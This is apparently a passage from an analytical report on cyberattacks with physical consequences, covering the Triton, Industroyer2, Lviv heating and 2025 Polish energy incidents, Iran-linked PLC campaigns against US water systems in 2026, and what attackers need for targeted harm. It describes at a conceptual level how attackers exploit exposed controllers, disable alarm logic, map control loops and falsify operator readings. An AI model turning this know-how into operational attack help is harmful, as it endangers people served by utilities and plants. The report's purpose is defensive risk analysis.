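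The most detailed official claim about the attackers' purpose comes from a criminal case that has not gone to trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced two indictments in 2022. One accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and unnamed others of involvement in the hack. The department said the hack was meant to enable future physical damage "with potentially catastrophic effects", according to a report carried by SpaceWar.

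This is plausible, because there are few innocent reasons to put malware in a safety controller. But the attackers could also have wanted a way to shut the plant down at will, or an option to hold in reserve. An explosion would also have required a further step, because disabling the safety system would not have pushed the process past its limits. The shutdowns exposed the intrusion before any such step, so it is unclear how much work the attackers still had to do.

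### Industroyer2 and the Lviv heating outage

In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the security company ESET announced that they had found a new version of Industroyer at a Ukrainian energy company. The attackers had set it to cut power at high-voltage substations on a particular evening, and had also planted wipers, programs that destroy data. The Ukrainian team said that defenders had stopped the attack in time. Press reports, citing an earlier government document, said that nine substations had briefly been switched off, but a Ukrainian official called that document preliminary.

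Early detection probably limited this attack. Ukrainian defenders had outside help and years of experience with attacks on their grid. The attackers had built the targets and timing into the attack, which makes it fairly clear that they intended to cause a blackout. There is no comparable evidence that they wanted to damage equipment. *Thrice Is Nice*, a slide presentation about the attacks on Ukraine's grid, calls the attacks' overall record "mixed", but it also takes Industroyer2 as evidence that cyberattacks have a place in an active war.

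In January 2024, much simpler malware caused a longer outage. FrostyGoop, which Dragos described that July, sends ordinary commands to industrial controllers in a widely used format. In Lviv, in western Ukraine, attackers sent such commands to a district heating company's controllers. The controllers then reported inaccurate measurements, and the system stopped heating properly. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather.

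No public account mentions broken boilers or pumps. The attackers seem to have wanted to cut off people's heating, and they did until engineers corrected the controllers. The harm was probably limited because apartment buildings cool slowly, which gave the engineers time, and because the equipment could work normally again once its readings were correct. A longer outage could have frozen pipes and endangered elderly or sick residents, even if the attackers had done nothing more.

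The heating outage in Lviv lasted roughly forty times as long as the power outage that Industroyer caused in 2016, though it affected a smaller area, and losing heat is hard to compare with losing electricity. Still, the sophistication of malware is a poor guide to the harm it is likely to cause. The Lviv attack was simpler. Its code had to do less, and it exploited a process that was already vulnerable to bad measurements.

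### Poland, 2025: wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during a period of low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their purpose was purely destructive.

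The attackers entered the substations that connect each farm to the distribution grid. The substations are usually unstaffed, and the grid operator supervises them remotely. The attackers got in through remote-access equipment that did not require a second login step, and many devices inside still had their factory-set passwords.

The attackers disabled several kinds of device by corrupting or deleting their software, or by changing their settings:

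- They put remote terminal units out of action, which cut the connection between the farms and the grid operator.
- In two cases they also disabled protective relays.
- They wiped some of the computers that showed local staff the state of the substation.
- At every affected farm they reset the converters that carry messages between older and newer equipment.

The farms kept generating electricity throughout. The remote terminal units had let the grid operator watch and control the sites from a distance, but the turbines and solar panels could run without them, just as the pump in the tank example could run without the operator's screen.

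According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to the farms to create a risk of disrupting generation. However, even losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at that time, because together they supplied too little of its power. Polish grid operators also usually require messages from these substations to pass through a simple serial connection. This probably helped, because it makes it harder for an intruder to move from a farm into the operator's own network.

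Some devices survived because the attack was poorly executed. It was at least partly automated, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network. Where the local computers had different administrator passwords, the attackers failed to break them and left those machines undamaged.

Disabling the two sets of relays was potentially more serious than losing contact, because a relay that has shut down cannot isolate an electrical fault. The attackers disabled protection at a couple of small sites, which the 2016 tool had failed to do in Kyiv. CERT Polska describes no resulting damage to power equipment and does not say the attackers planned to combine the loss of protection with a fault.

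It is unclear why the attackers did not try to stop the farms from generating power. They may not have known how, or they may have cared more about destroying as many devices as possible in one day. They may also have held back deliberately, but nothing in the investigation establishes this. Destroying the devices also limited what they could do next, because an attacker cannot send commands to a substation through a ruined remote terminal unit.

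A senior Polish minister said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's analysis of the wind and solar farms does not support this. He may have been thinking of the attack on the larger of the two heat plants, which supplies heat to about that many customers.

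### Poland, 2025: the two heat plants

A combined heat and power plant makes electricity and supplies hot water or steam for heating. The larger plant serves nearly half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, intruders in its network stole login details and showed particular interest in the computers that supervise the industrial equipment. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people returned late in the year.

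On the morning of 29 December, the attackers sent a wiper to computers across the plant's internal network. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security program stopped it by monitoring decoy files that no legitimate program had reason to change. By then the wiper was running on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly modified version, which also failed, and they tried to destroy data on some servers directly.

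Security software did the most to limit the damage at this plant. It is unclear whether a successful wipe would have interrupted the heating. The attackers had explored the industrial systems, but the wiper was designed to destroy files and did not send commands to machinery.

The attackers got much closer to the machinery at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. This attack became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had started at one of the wind farms and reached the plant through a private mobile-data network that the grid operator used to communicate with both sites. A misconfiguration let devices on that network contact each other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real-world attack by this route.

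The attackers explored the plant's network for about a week. On 29 December they stopped several PLCs and locked them with passwords so that staff could not restart or change them. A steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process shut down. The attackers also reset network equipment to slow the recovery.

Staff started restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the attack began to affect it. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, but the interruption was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. If the backups had been missing or out of date, the passwords alone could have caused a much longer outage in very cold weather.

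The attackers' choice of action also mattered. Plants prepare for turbine shutdowns, but making a turbine run dangerously would have required more knowledge of the process and a way past the turbine's protections. As Assante and Lee argued, attackers need to know less about a process if they only want to stop it.

CERT Polska cannot rule out that the attackers tried to do more. They connected to two drives that control motor speed, but investigators could not establish what the attackers did there, if anything. They also tried and failed to reach another manufacturer's drives, probably because their exploration had been incomplete. Their last action inside the plant was to look at its supervision system, most likely to check the effect of the attack.

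Staff did not realise that this was an attack. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The council at Maroochy had also suspected its new installation at first. The public record may therefore be missing attacks that caused only a short disruption, including some by capable attackers who failed to do more damage.

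Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attacks it described in January to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts connect to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News (2026) notes that ESET and Dragos had attributed the activity to a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw some similarities with the tools of Sandworm, which has a long record of destructive attacks in Ukraine, but considered them too general to settle the matter. The Record reports that the attacks were formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026.

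Who carried out the attack affects how we should interpret its clumsiness. CERT Polska says this was the first publicly described destructive operation by the Static Tundra group. If the group was new to sabotage, it could do better next time. The crude methods are more likely to have been deliberate if an experienced group was responsible.

### Would the same limits hold again?

The table sets the known effects beside the evidence about intent.

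| Case | Known effect | Main limit | Evidence about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Up to 225,000 customers without power for 3 to 6 hours | Manual restoration | Outage clearly intended; no sign of planned damage |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Outage of just over an hour | Coding errors and incomplete access | Slowik infers a plan to damage equipment |
| Triton, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | Attack error and a safety system that stopped the plant | US prosecutors allege preparation for physical damage |
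| Industroyer2, 2022 | No lasting blackout | Early detection | Malware set to cut power |
| Lviv, 2024 | More than 600 buildings without heat for almost two days | Repair of the controllers | Loss of heating probably intended |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | Lost devices not needed for generation; small share of the grid | Destruction intended; desire for an outage unproven |
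| Larger Polish heat plant, 2025 | Some attempted data destruction | Security software | Data destruction intended |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment briefly stopped | Operators with backups | Disruption intended; further aims unknown |

Drawing on a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that cyber operations often fall short because speed, intensity and control work against each other. An attacker who wants a stronger effect usually has to spend longer preparing or accept a greater risk that something will go wrong. In a later article for Lawfare, he adds that most computer systems are not designed to cause physical harm, and that making a system behave in unexpected ways can easily have unintended consequences.

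The theory fits several of these cases. The 2016 and Triton attackers attempted the most intense effects, and both lost control of their tools. The attackers in 2015 and in Lviv settled for interrupting a service and largely succeeded. But Maschmeyer is mainly explaining why cyber operations have limited strategic value, and an attack that is useless in a war could still injure people at one plant. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that even the verdict of limited strategic value ignores several key factors.

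Maschmeyer also says that the trade-offs apply under a given set of circumstances, so better tools could let attackers improve on all three at once. AI could plausibly help attackers fix the faults in the 2016 and Triton code if they also had suitable equipment to test it on. It could also have let the attackers in the Polish case examine more devices in the week they spent at the smaller plant. It would not have changed the electrical role of 30 small wind and solar farms, or the ability of Ukrainian crews to close a breaker by hand. Utilities can lose that manual fallback without an attack if they stop keeping staff who know how to run the system by hand.

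## How common are physical consequences, and how much can attackers do with little expertise?

In 2025, a cyberattack that interrupted physical operations became public about once a week worldwide. Nearly all of these attacks stopped production or deliveries, and none is known to have injured anyone. In most cases the attackers probably never touched a controller. Those who do reach controllers often need little skill, because the owners have left them open to the internet. Until recently, attackers used this access to cause overflows, low water pressure and short outages. In 2026, however, a group affiliated with Iran used it to disable alarms and automatic shutdowns in the United States, which is much more dangerous.

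### What the usual count includes

The usual base rate comes from an annual count by Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, and ICS STRIVE, a public repository of industrial incidents. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. It includes only deliberate attacks that are on the public record and had a physical consequence, such as a production delay, broken equipment, a spill or an injury. It covers manufacturing, transport, building automation and infrastructure, but not hospitals, shops or telephone networks. An attack that hits only office computers still counts if it stops production.

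Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, calls the 2025 drop the first in six years. The count had jumped around 2020, mainly because of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, calls the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

That is far from Waterfall's earlier forecast, quoted by Reed (2023), that cyberattacks would shut down 15,000 industrial sites in 2027. Waterfall had extrapolated from rapid growth in 2022, when attacks affected just over 150 sites. The number of sites is a poor basis for a trend because a few attacks can account for most of the total. Peterson notes that three incidents in 2024 accounted for 956 sites, and that the latest edition omits the site count.

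The true number of incidents is certainly higher than 57. Ginter and colleagues accept this but doubt that there are huge numbers of hidden cases. They cite a SANS survey in which 22 percent of 330 respondents had suffered a security incident within a year, and 15 percent of those incidents had degraded or stopped an engineering system. That is only about ten cases, but it is 3 percent of the respondents. If 3 percent of all industrial organisations had such an incident every year, the total would be far above 57. However, the survey also counted staff mistakes and minor faults, so it doesn't show whether the hidden total is large.

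Their other argument, that people notice power outages, is better. The count probably includes most serious incidents in open societies, but it probably misses many short stoppages like the one at the smaller Polish heat plant, which staff first blamed on a contractor.

### Ransomware, damage and deaths

The table combines the published list for 2025 with Peterson's figures for 2024. The unknown cases for 2024 are what remains of the total.

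| Attacker | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | 45 | 24 |
| Unknown or other | 24 | 19 |
| Hacktivists | 1 | 11 |
| States | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 76 | 57 |

Peterson counts 23 ransomware cases in 2025, but the list has 24. Ginter and colleagues say a clear majority of such attacks are ransomware, which is true for 2025 only if most of the unknown cases were ransomware too. They think most were, because hacktivists usually boast about their attacks and state attacks are rare. That seems reasonable, but nobody can check it.

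We don't know how many of the ransomware cases hit only IT systems, because 65 percent of the public reports for 2025 had too little detail to explain how the attack affected operations. In earlier years, attackers compromised OT directly in roughly 30 percent of cases. In another 30 percent, the owners shut down as a precaution, and in another 30 percent, the plant depended on an office system that failed. The rest were supply problems. If 2025 was similar, attackers compromised OT directly in about 17 of the 57 cases.

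An attack on office systems can stop a factory, as happened in the most expensive case, at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The attackers used stolen login details to get into the IT network. Once its business software was down, the company could not order parts automatically, and its plants stopped for up to five weeks. Ginter and colleagues put the cost to the British economy at up to $2.5 billion. Nothing in their account suggests that the attackers accessed any machines on the production line.

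CIO Influence reports that Dragos saw ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rise by 64 percent in the same year, 2025. The two findings are compatible because Dragos counted attacks whether or not they stopped production. Ginter and colleagues also say that more criminals now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, which leaves the machines running.

Ginter writes that the 57 attacks caused "real-world damage", but nearly all of them were disruptions in the sense used here. The list for 2025 records no injuries or deaths. The clearest candidate for damage is a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea after false satellite signals confused its navigation, which was not an attack on an industrial controller. But the list also leaves out the Polish attacks of December 2025 as a near miss because power and heat kept flowing, even though the attackers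 probably damaged some control devices beyond repair.

No public account appears to establish that a cyberattack on OT has killed anyone. In the nearest confirmed case, a London hospital trust said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test during a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death. That attack hit IT, in a sector that Waterfall does not track. An attack on OT could have killed someone without investigators recognising it, since fatal accidents at plants usually have more ordinary explanations.

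The low numbers partly reflect what attackers want. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues that organised criminals avoid hurting people because it is bad for business, and that states must worry about retaliation. If he is right, the low numbers are a poor guide to what would happen if someone who wanted to cause destruction acquired the same skills.

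### Attacks on exposed controllers, 2021 to 2025

The best-known reported attack on a water plant, in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have involved an intruder. In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that someone had taken remote control of a computer at the plant and set a caustic chemical to a dangerous level. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably caused it by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The incident may still help show how easily a wrong setting can enter a control system, but it is no longer good evidence that an outsider came close to poisoning a town's water.

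The attacks on Unitronics controllers are much better established. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), joint advisory AA26-097A, summarises that campaign. From November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in several US sectors, including water. The attackers replaced the valid control programs with their own. The agencies say people are still finding the malicious code more than two years later.

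In January 2024, a water tank overflowed in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, after pro-Russian hacktivists got into its control system through a remote connection. The overflow wet a street and wasted some water, but staff switched to manual control and the town did not lose its water supply. Much as in the tank example, the attackers had found settings that the process depended on, and evidently no independent cut-out stopped the water in time.

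In April 2025, attackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam through a web control panel protected by a weak password. According to Ginter and colleagues, an extra 497 litres a second flowed out for four hours, or about 7,000 cubic metres in total. The river below can carry 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow used about 2.5 percent of its capacity and put nobody at risk. The same action could have been dangerous at a dam above a smaller stream, or with people standing in the riverbed. The attackers may not have known whether opening the valve would endanger anyone.

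Two other entries for 2025 are similar. In August, attackers took over an operator's screen at a small Polish hydroelectric plant and changed settings until the turbine and generator stopped. In October, the Canadian government disclosed that hacktivists had tampered with the water pressure at a utility, degrading service to its community.

In all of these cases except the doubtful one at Oldsmar, the attackers skipped most of Assante and Lee's first stage, the intrusion, and did very little of the second. This is why the results were uneven. Someone who changes values on an unfamiliar screen may stop a turbine, overfill a tank or have no effect.

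Attackers still have many exposed controllers to try. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) cites an April 2026 scan by Censys, a company that maps the internet. The scan found 5,219 internet addresses worldwide that responded as devices from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. Many were on mobile-phone networks, which suggests the devices are at pump stations, substations and other remote sites whose owners wanted a cheap way to monitor them.

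That figure covers only one manufacturer, and some of the devices may be hard to misuse or unimportant. Palo Alto Networks' *Strengthen Operational Resilience Against Targeted OT Threats* reports a 332 percent increase in exposed OT devices, but these include many kinds of equipment besides controllers, and the company sells protection for such devices.

### The Iran-affiliated campaign of 2026

War between Iran, the United States and Israel broke out on 28 February 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that intrusions at American water and energy systems began shortly afterwards. On 7 April, six US agencies, including the FBI, said in the first version of advisory AA26-097A that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs at water utilities, energy companies and local governments since at least March. They thought the escalation was likely a response to the war. But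 they also listed servers that the group had used since January 2025, so it was probably preparing well before the war.

The attackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to controllers on the public internet. They copied project files, which contain the controllers' programs and settings, and changed the data on operators' screens. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

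The theft of project files matters because the control program in them shows an attacker which values the controller relies on, what it does with them and where its limits lie. At a small site, the program may contain much of the process knowledge that Assante and Lee's second stage requires, though it does not show how thick a pipe is or who works beside it. An attacker who finds an exposed controller can therefore get access and some of the necessary knowledge from the same device. TechTarget reports that Dragos has seen several groups steal configuration files and alarm data to work out how to disrupt a process.

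On 22 July the agencies, now joined by the Treasury, updated the advisory to add that the group was also targeting controllers made by Schneider Electric and Siemens, and was changing and deleting parts of the control programs. The attackers may have become more aggressive since April, or investigators may have found activity they had missed earlier.

IOActive's summary of the update says that the attackers disabled safety shutdown and alarm functions at one confirmed US victim. The advisory largely supports this, but across two separate passages. In one, the FBI says that the attackers loaded a malicious project file onto a controller at one US victim. The new program kept the instructions needed to run the rest of the process, but overrode those that kept it within safe limits. The other passage describes the campaign's effects in general, and says that changes to the programs "disabled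 critical shutdown and alarm logic", which allowed systems to enter unsafe conditions without warning the operators.

These may well be the same incident, but the agencies do not say so. They also do not say how many sites lost their alarms or whether any process became unsafe. They do not mention a safety instrumented system, so the disabled shutdowns were probably part of the ordinary control program. In the tank example, the attackers would have deleted the instruction to stop the pump at a high water level, but the float switch would still have worked. There is no public information on whether the real victim had anything like a float switch.

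Even with these gaps, this is the most worrying finding about exposed controllers so far. Staff soon notice an overflowing tank or a stopped turbine, but a process can run normally without its alarms for weeks, until a second command or an ordinary fault pushes it past a limit. Slowik suspected a similar plan in Kyiv in 2016, but the relay tool failed. In this case the attackers apparently removed the protection, although the agencies report no broken equipment or injuries.

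Part of the campaign took skill. The agencies describe the targeting as opportunistic and say their advisory does not concern a new vulnerability, so getting in was easy. Rewriting a program so that the process keeps running without its limits is harder, and takes someone who can read and write control programs competently. Because access was easy, those people could spend their effort on the process instead of on breaking in.

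The main defences are simple. The agencies tell owners to disconnect controllers from the internet and, if a controller has a physical mode switch, to set it to the position that prevents remote changes. They also warn staff to check the program first, because the switch would lock in any changes attackers had already made.

### Water systems in July and August 2026

A few days after the update, attackers began locking American water utilities out of their controllers. In a joint notice with the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI (2026) said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, and some of the attacks had degraded water operations. Turan (2026) reports in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* that the victims included more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. The attackers changed passwords and network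 addresses, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment.

The physical effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into pipes, according to the FBI, as reported in Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026). Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reports that the town of Braham, Minnesota, temporarily lost the use of its treatment plant.

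In August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reported that CISA had seen attackers target more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector in July. The attacks led to long periods of manual operation and to boil-water notices. TechRadar also cites The Register's figure of at least 12 affected states. Some of the targeted systems may not have suffered a physical effect.

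State officials said the incidents had not compromised drinking water quality, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026). The boil-water notices don't contradict this, because utilities often issue them as a precaution when pressure drops. If contaminated water made a few people ill, though, health authorities might take a long time to connect the illness with an attack.

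It is unclear who was responsible for the attacks. Federal officials reportedly consider Iran the likely culprit, according to Landers and Hudgins in *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*. Engadget describes a memo in which a Minnesota intelligence centre found that the attacks there matched the campaign in the April advisory. But intelligence agencies had not reached a definite conclusion by early August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and President Trump blamed Minnesota's government. Turan writes that investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

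The techniques don't show whether the same group carried out both sets of attacks. Both targeted exposed controllers, mostly from the same manufacturer, but the July attacks hit different models, and the notice describes lockouts while the advisory describes altered programs. The same group could have switched to a faster method that works on many sites at once. An unrelated group could also have read the advisory and looked for similar devices, since locking someone out of a controller takes far less skill than rewriting its program.

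*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) found growing support after the campaign for stricter oversight of water utilities and for more money to help them. On 19 August, US agencies issued a separate advisory about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. Siemens describes this as a potential active threat.

### How much harm could this route do?

The known harm from exposed controllers consists of interrupted services, local flooding, wasted water and repair costs. This harm is mild given the number of attempts, partly because of which controllers are exposed. A controller on a mobile-phone connection is more likely to run a remote pump than a furnace, and a random change to a pump usually causes a mess or has no effect.

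Events in the summer of 2026 make it harder to assume that the harm will stay local. A single water utility can run its pumps by hand for a while, but small utilities have few staff, and their neighbours cannot lend workers if they have the same problem. An attack on dozens of systems in one region could leave some of them without pressure for days. People would then be at risk from contaminated water and from fires that hydrants could not supply enough water to fight. Waterfall might still record all this as one incident, so its annual count may not show how much worse the year was.

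Injury at a single site is also plausible, especially where attackers have removed the alarms and nothing outside the controller limits the process. It would still take some bad luck or an attacker who understood the site, but thousands of exposed controllers and repeated campaigns make that bad luck more likely. None of these cases comes close to a precise, destructive attack on a large, well-protected plant.

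AI would add little to the simplest of these attacks, because someone who can open a valve by exploiting a weak password does not need a language model to write code. AI would more plausibly help with the work the Iran-affiliated group did after it got in, when it had to read unfamiliar control programs and change them without stopping the process. If AI makes that work easier, attackers who can now only lock a utility out of its controllers might learn to do it too.

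## What does an attacker need beyond working code?

To cause a specific kind of physical harm, an attacker needs access to the right network, a way to tell which machine is which, and knowledge of the industrial process. The attacker must then design a harmful effect, test it on similar equipment, pick the right moment and stay unnoticed for long enough. AI that writes code faster speeds up only part of this work, perhaps a small part. It could matter much more if it also helps with the engineering.

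Assante and Lee's model combines most of these requirements into a single step, developing the attack. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi object that this leaves out how an attacker gets from exploring a plant to harming it. They tried to fill the gap by planning an attack on a small water system in their laboratory. They studied targeted attacks, which change a physical process in a chosen way without anyone noticing, and they accept that untargeted disruption can be easy.

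### Getting to the right machine

Access is the most familiar requirement. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015), which works through a complete attack on a simulated chemical plant, describes gaining access as largely the same as breaking into any other network. A plant has to exchange data with its head office, suppliers and regulators, and an intruder may be able to use any of those connections.

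The connections are often badly guarded. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the company's latest annual report, 81 percent of its assessments found poor separation between office and plant networks. Stolen remote-access credentials played a part in 73 percent of all incidents Dragos has handled. Companies that call in Dragos after an incident are not a random sample, but the figures fit the cases in earlier sections.

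Attackers can also get their access from another group. Dragos watched one group, which it calls SYLVANITE, break into industrial companies and hand the access to another, VOLTZITE, which specialises in OT. Sivesind (2026) writes in *OT/ICS Report* that this division of labour cuts the time from break-in to physical impact from weeks to days. For that to be true, the second group must already know what to do once inside.

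The attacker then has to work out what the controller's data means. A controller gives every sensor reading, motor command and stored setting an address in memory, which engineers may or may not label with a readable name such as "Valve 1". The PLC in the tank example might hold several hundred numbers, one of which is the set point. A number that rises and falls slowly could be the water level in that tank or in a different one. Green and colleagues count matching these addresses to physical equipment among the most time-consuming parts of the job. When they wrote in 2017, few ready-made tools could help, because each manufacturer had its own formats.

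### Learning how the plant behaves

Krotofil and colleagues consider this the hardest and slowest stage. They suggest that ten chemical engineers asked to build a plant for the same product might build ten very different plants. Each engineer would choose different pumps and valves, which would change the sizes of the pipes and tanks, and therefore the controls. Knowing how such plants work in general is not enough to predict what a particular one will do. An attacker who simply tries to overheat a tank will probably only set off the emergency shutdown and the pressure-relief valves.

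Green and colleagues examined the sources of information within their laboratory system and found that none gave a complete picture of it. A copy of the control program from an engineer's computer usually includes the engineer's comments, but a copy taken from the controller itself may lack them, and without them the program is extremely hard to follow. This limits what the Iran-affiliated group could have learned from the project files it copied from American controllers, unless it had other documents to compare them with.

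Some of the most important facts may not be in the program. The laboratory system had valves that physically prevented water from flowing backwards. The piping diagram showed them, but control programs often leave out mechanical parts like these. The float switch in the tank example is another such part, and an attacker who read only the PLC's program would not know it existed.

Even complete documents leave out how the process responds to changes over time. Stopping a pump may raise the pressure in a pipe upstream, and the attacker needs to know how quickly. Krotofil and colleagues argue that no diagram is detailed enough to predict this accurately, so the attacker has to make small changes to the running plant and watch what happens. That gives the defenders a good chance to notice. Documents can also be wrong. Even in the simulated plant, the researchers found that one valve's function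 differed from the published description.

### Designing, testing and timing the effect

An attacker who understands a process still has to think of a way to harm it. Krotofil and colleagues say that this stage is the least familiar to hackers and often requires a specialist. Specialists may also find it difficult. When asked to attack a cookie factory, a group of engineers all suggested some version of adding too much salt. People who run a process every day tend to think about spoiling the product, because that is what they normally worry about. In the real incident that the paper compares this with, a food factory's pipes clogged and the owners had to replace them.

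The attacker then has to test the design. Common controllers are easy enough to buy, but the furnace or row of compressors they control is harder to get. This is why Langner stressed the working cascade that he believes Stuxnet's makers had. A simulation is cheaper, and Krotofil and colleagues used one, but in 2015 they could find very few realistic models of industrial processes that were open to researchers. A model built from published data also shows how a typical plant behaves, and the target may differ in a detail the attack depends on. Without thorough testing, an attack can fail as the relay tool used in Kyiv in 2016 did, because of errors in its code.

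Timing matters because the same command can be harmless at one moment and destructive at another. Ten minutes of unwanted pumping does no harm if the tank is empty. The older of Stuxnet's two attacks waited for a combination of plant conditions that Langner thinks might occur only very rarely. The speed of the harm also matters, because a shutdown after a few minutes is too late if the harm takes seconds, while slower harm gives the protections and staff time to respond.

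### Staying unnoticed

An attacker can't hide damage to a physical process by deleting log files, as an intruder in an office network can hide a break-in, because somebody will come to look at a broken machine whatever the logs show. A very fast attack may not need to be hidden, but a slow one needs to keep the operators from reacting, usually with false readings. Green and colleagues point out that the deception has to start before the manipulation does.

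In Green and colleagues' laboratory system, the attacker's aim was only to make one tank overflow into its surroundings. A local screen showed the water level, so the attacker had to falsify that reading. But a sensor on the neighbouring tank reported separately to a remote control room, where anyone could have used its readings to work out what was happening. The attacker therefore had to deceive two groups of people who were looking at different instruments. The public can also raise the alarm. During the attacks on Ukraine's grid, according to Green and colleagues, the attackers blocked a call centre's phone lines so that customers could not report problems.

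Real plants may be easier to fool than this suggests. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos' estimate that fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have monitoring. Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46 percent of its assessments, but companies that pay for an assessment presumably care more about security than most.

Staff often notice trouble before any security software does. About 30 percent of the incidents that Dragos handled in 2025 began with workers reporting strange behaviour. But 82 percent of organisations had no clear rule for when a strange event should lead to a cyber investigation, and often nobody had recorded the network data that could have shown whether an attack was the cause. An attacker may therefore be able to hide the cause of a disruption even when staff can see its effects, as happened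 for a while at the smaller Polish heat plant.

### Control-loop mapping

According to Dragos, several state-linked groups were systematically collecting the kind of knowledge that Green and colleagues describe in 2025. The company calls this control-loop mapping, which means working out which devices measure a process, which issue commands and which carry them out, and how commands travel between them. For the tank, an attacker would want to know which screen changes the set point, which PLC reads it, which pump responds and which meter records the flow.

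The best evidence comes from data stolen from companies. Dragos saw VOLTZITE use the software on engineering workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data. Dragos also said in a press release on Business Wire that the group was investigating which conditions would make a process shut down. Another group, AZURITE, also targeted engineering workstations and took similar files. Dragos now places VOLTZITE in the second stage of Assante and Lee's model. Someone who knows what triggers a shutdown could stop a plant on demand, or push a process hard without setting off its protections. Dragos does not report that VOLTZITE has done either.

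The evidence from outside is weaker. Between March and July 2025, a group called KAMACITE scanned internet-connected industrial devices in the United States, including operator screens, motor drives, meters and mobile-network gateways. Dragos infers from which devices the group scanned, and in what order, that it wanted to map whole control loops. But Dragos found no sign that the group had broken into any of them, and someone looking for any vulnerable device could have scanned the same ones. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* accepts the mapping interpretation, but it relies on Dragos's report and so does not confirm it independently.

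Dragos also describes the information that AZURITE stole as useful only for disrupting operations, which seems too strong. Krotofil and colleagues mention earlier spying campaigns against oil and chemical companies that sought design documents, formulas and manufacturing processes. A rival manufacturer might want a configuration file for the same reasons. It is harder to think of a commercial reason for studying what makes a plant shut down.

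The stolen files probably remove a lot of guesswork about how a process behaves, though Help Net Security goes further and concludes that attackers who map control loops no longer need to guess. The files show which devices are connected and where the alarm limits are, so an attacker has less to find out on the running plant, where someone might notice. But they don't show how long a disturbance takes to travel down a particular pipe, or whether a worker has wired in a switch that nobody added to the drawings.

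Attackers may not need to enter the plant to get such files. The SANS Institute notes that engineering firms and equipment suppliers often hold detailed documentation for many sites, so one theft could help them attack dozens of sites.

### Is know-how the main barrier?

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian security company's industrial team, describes many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* generalizes from the review. It argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years and that many people want to wreck a plant, but that they lack an understanding of the machinery, which normally takes years of work in an industry to acquire.

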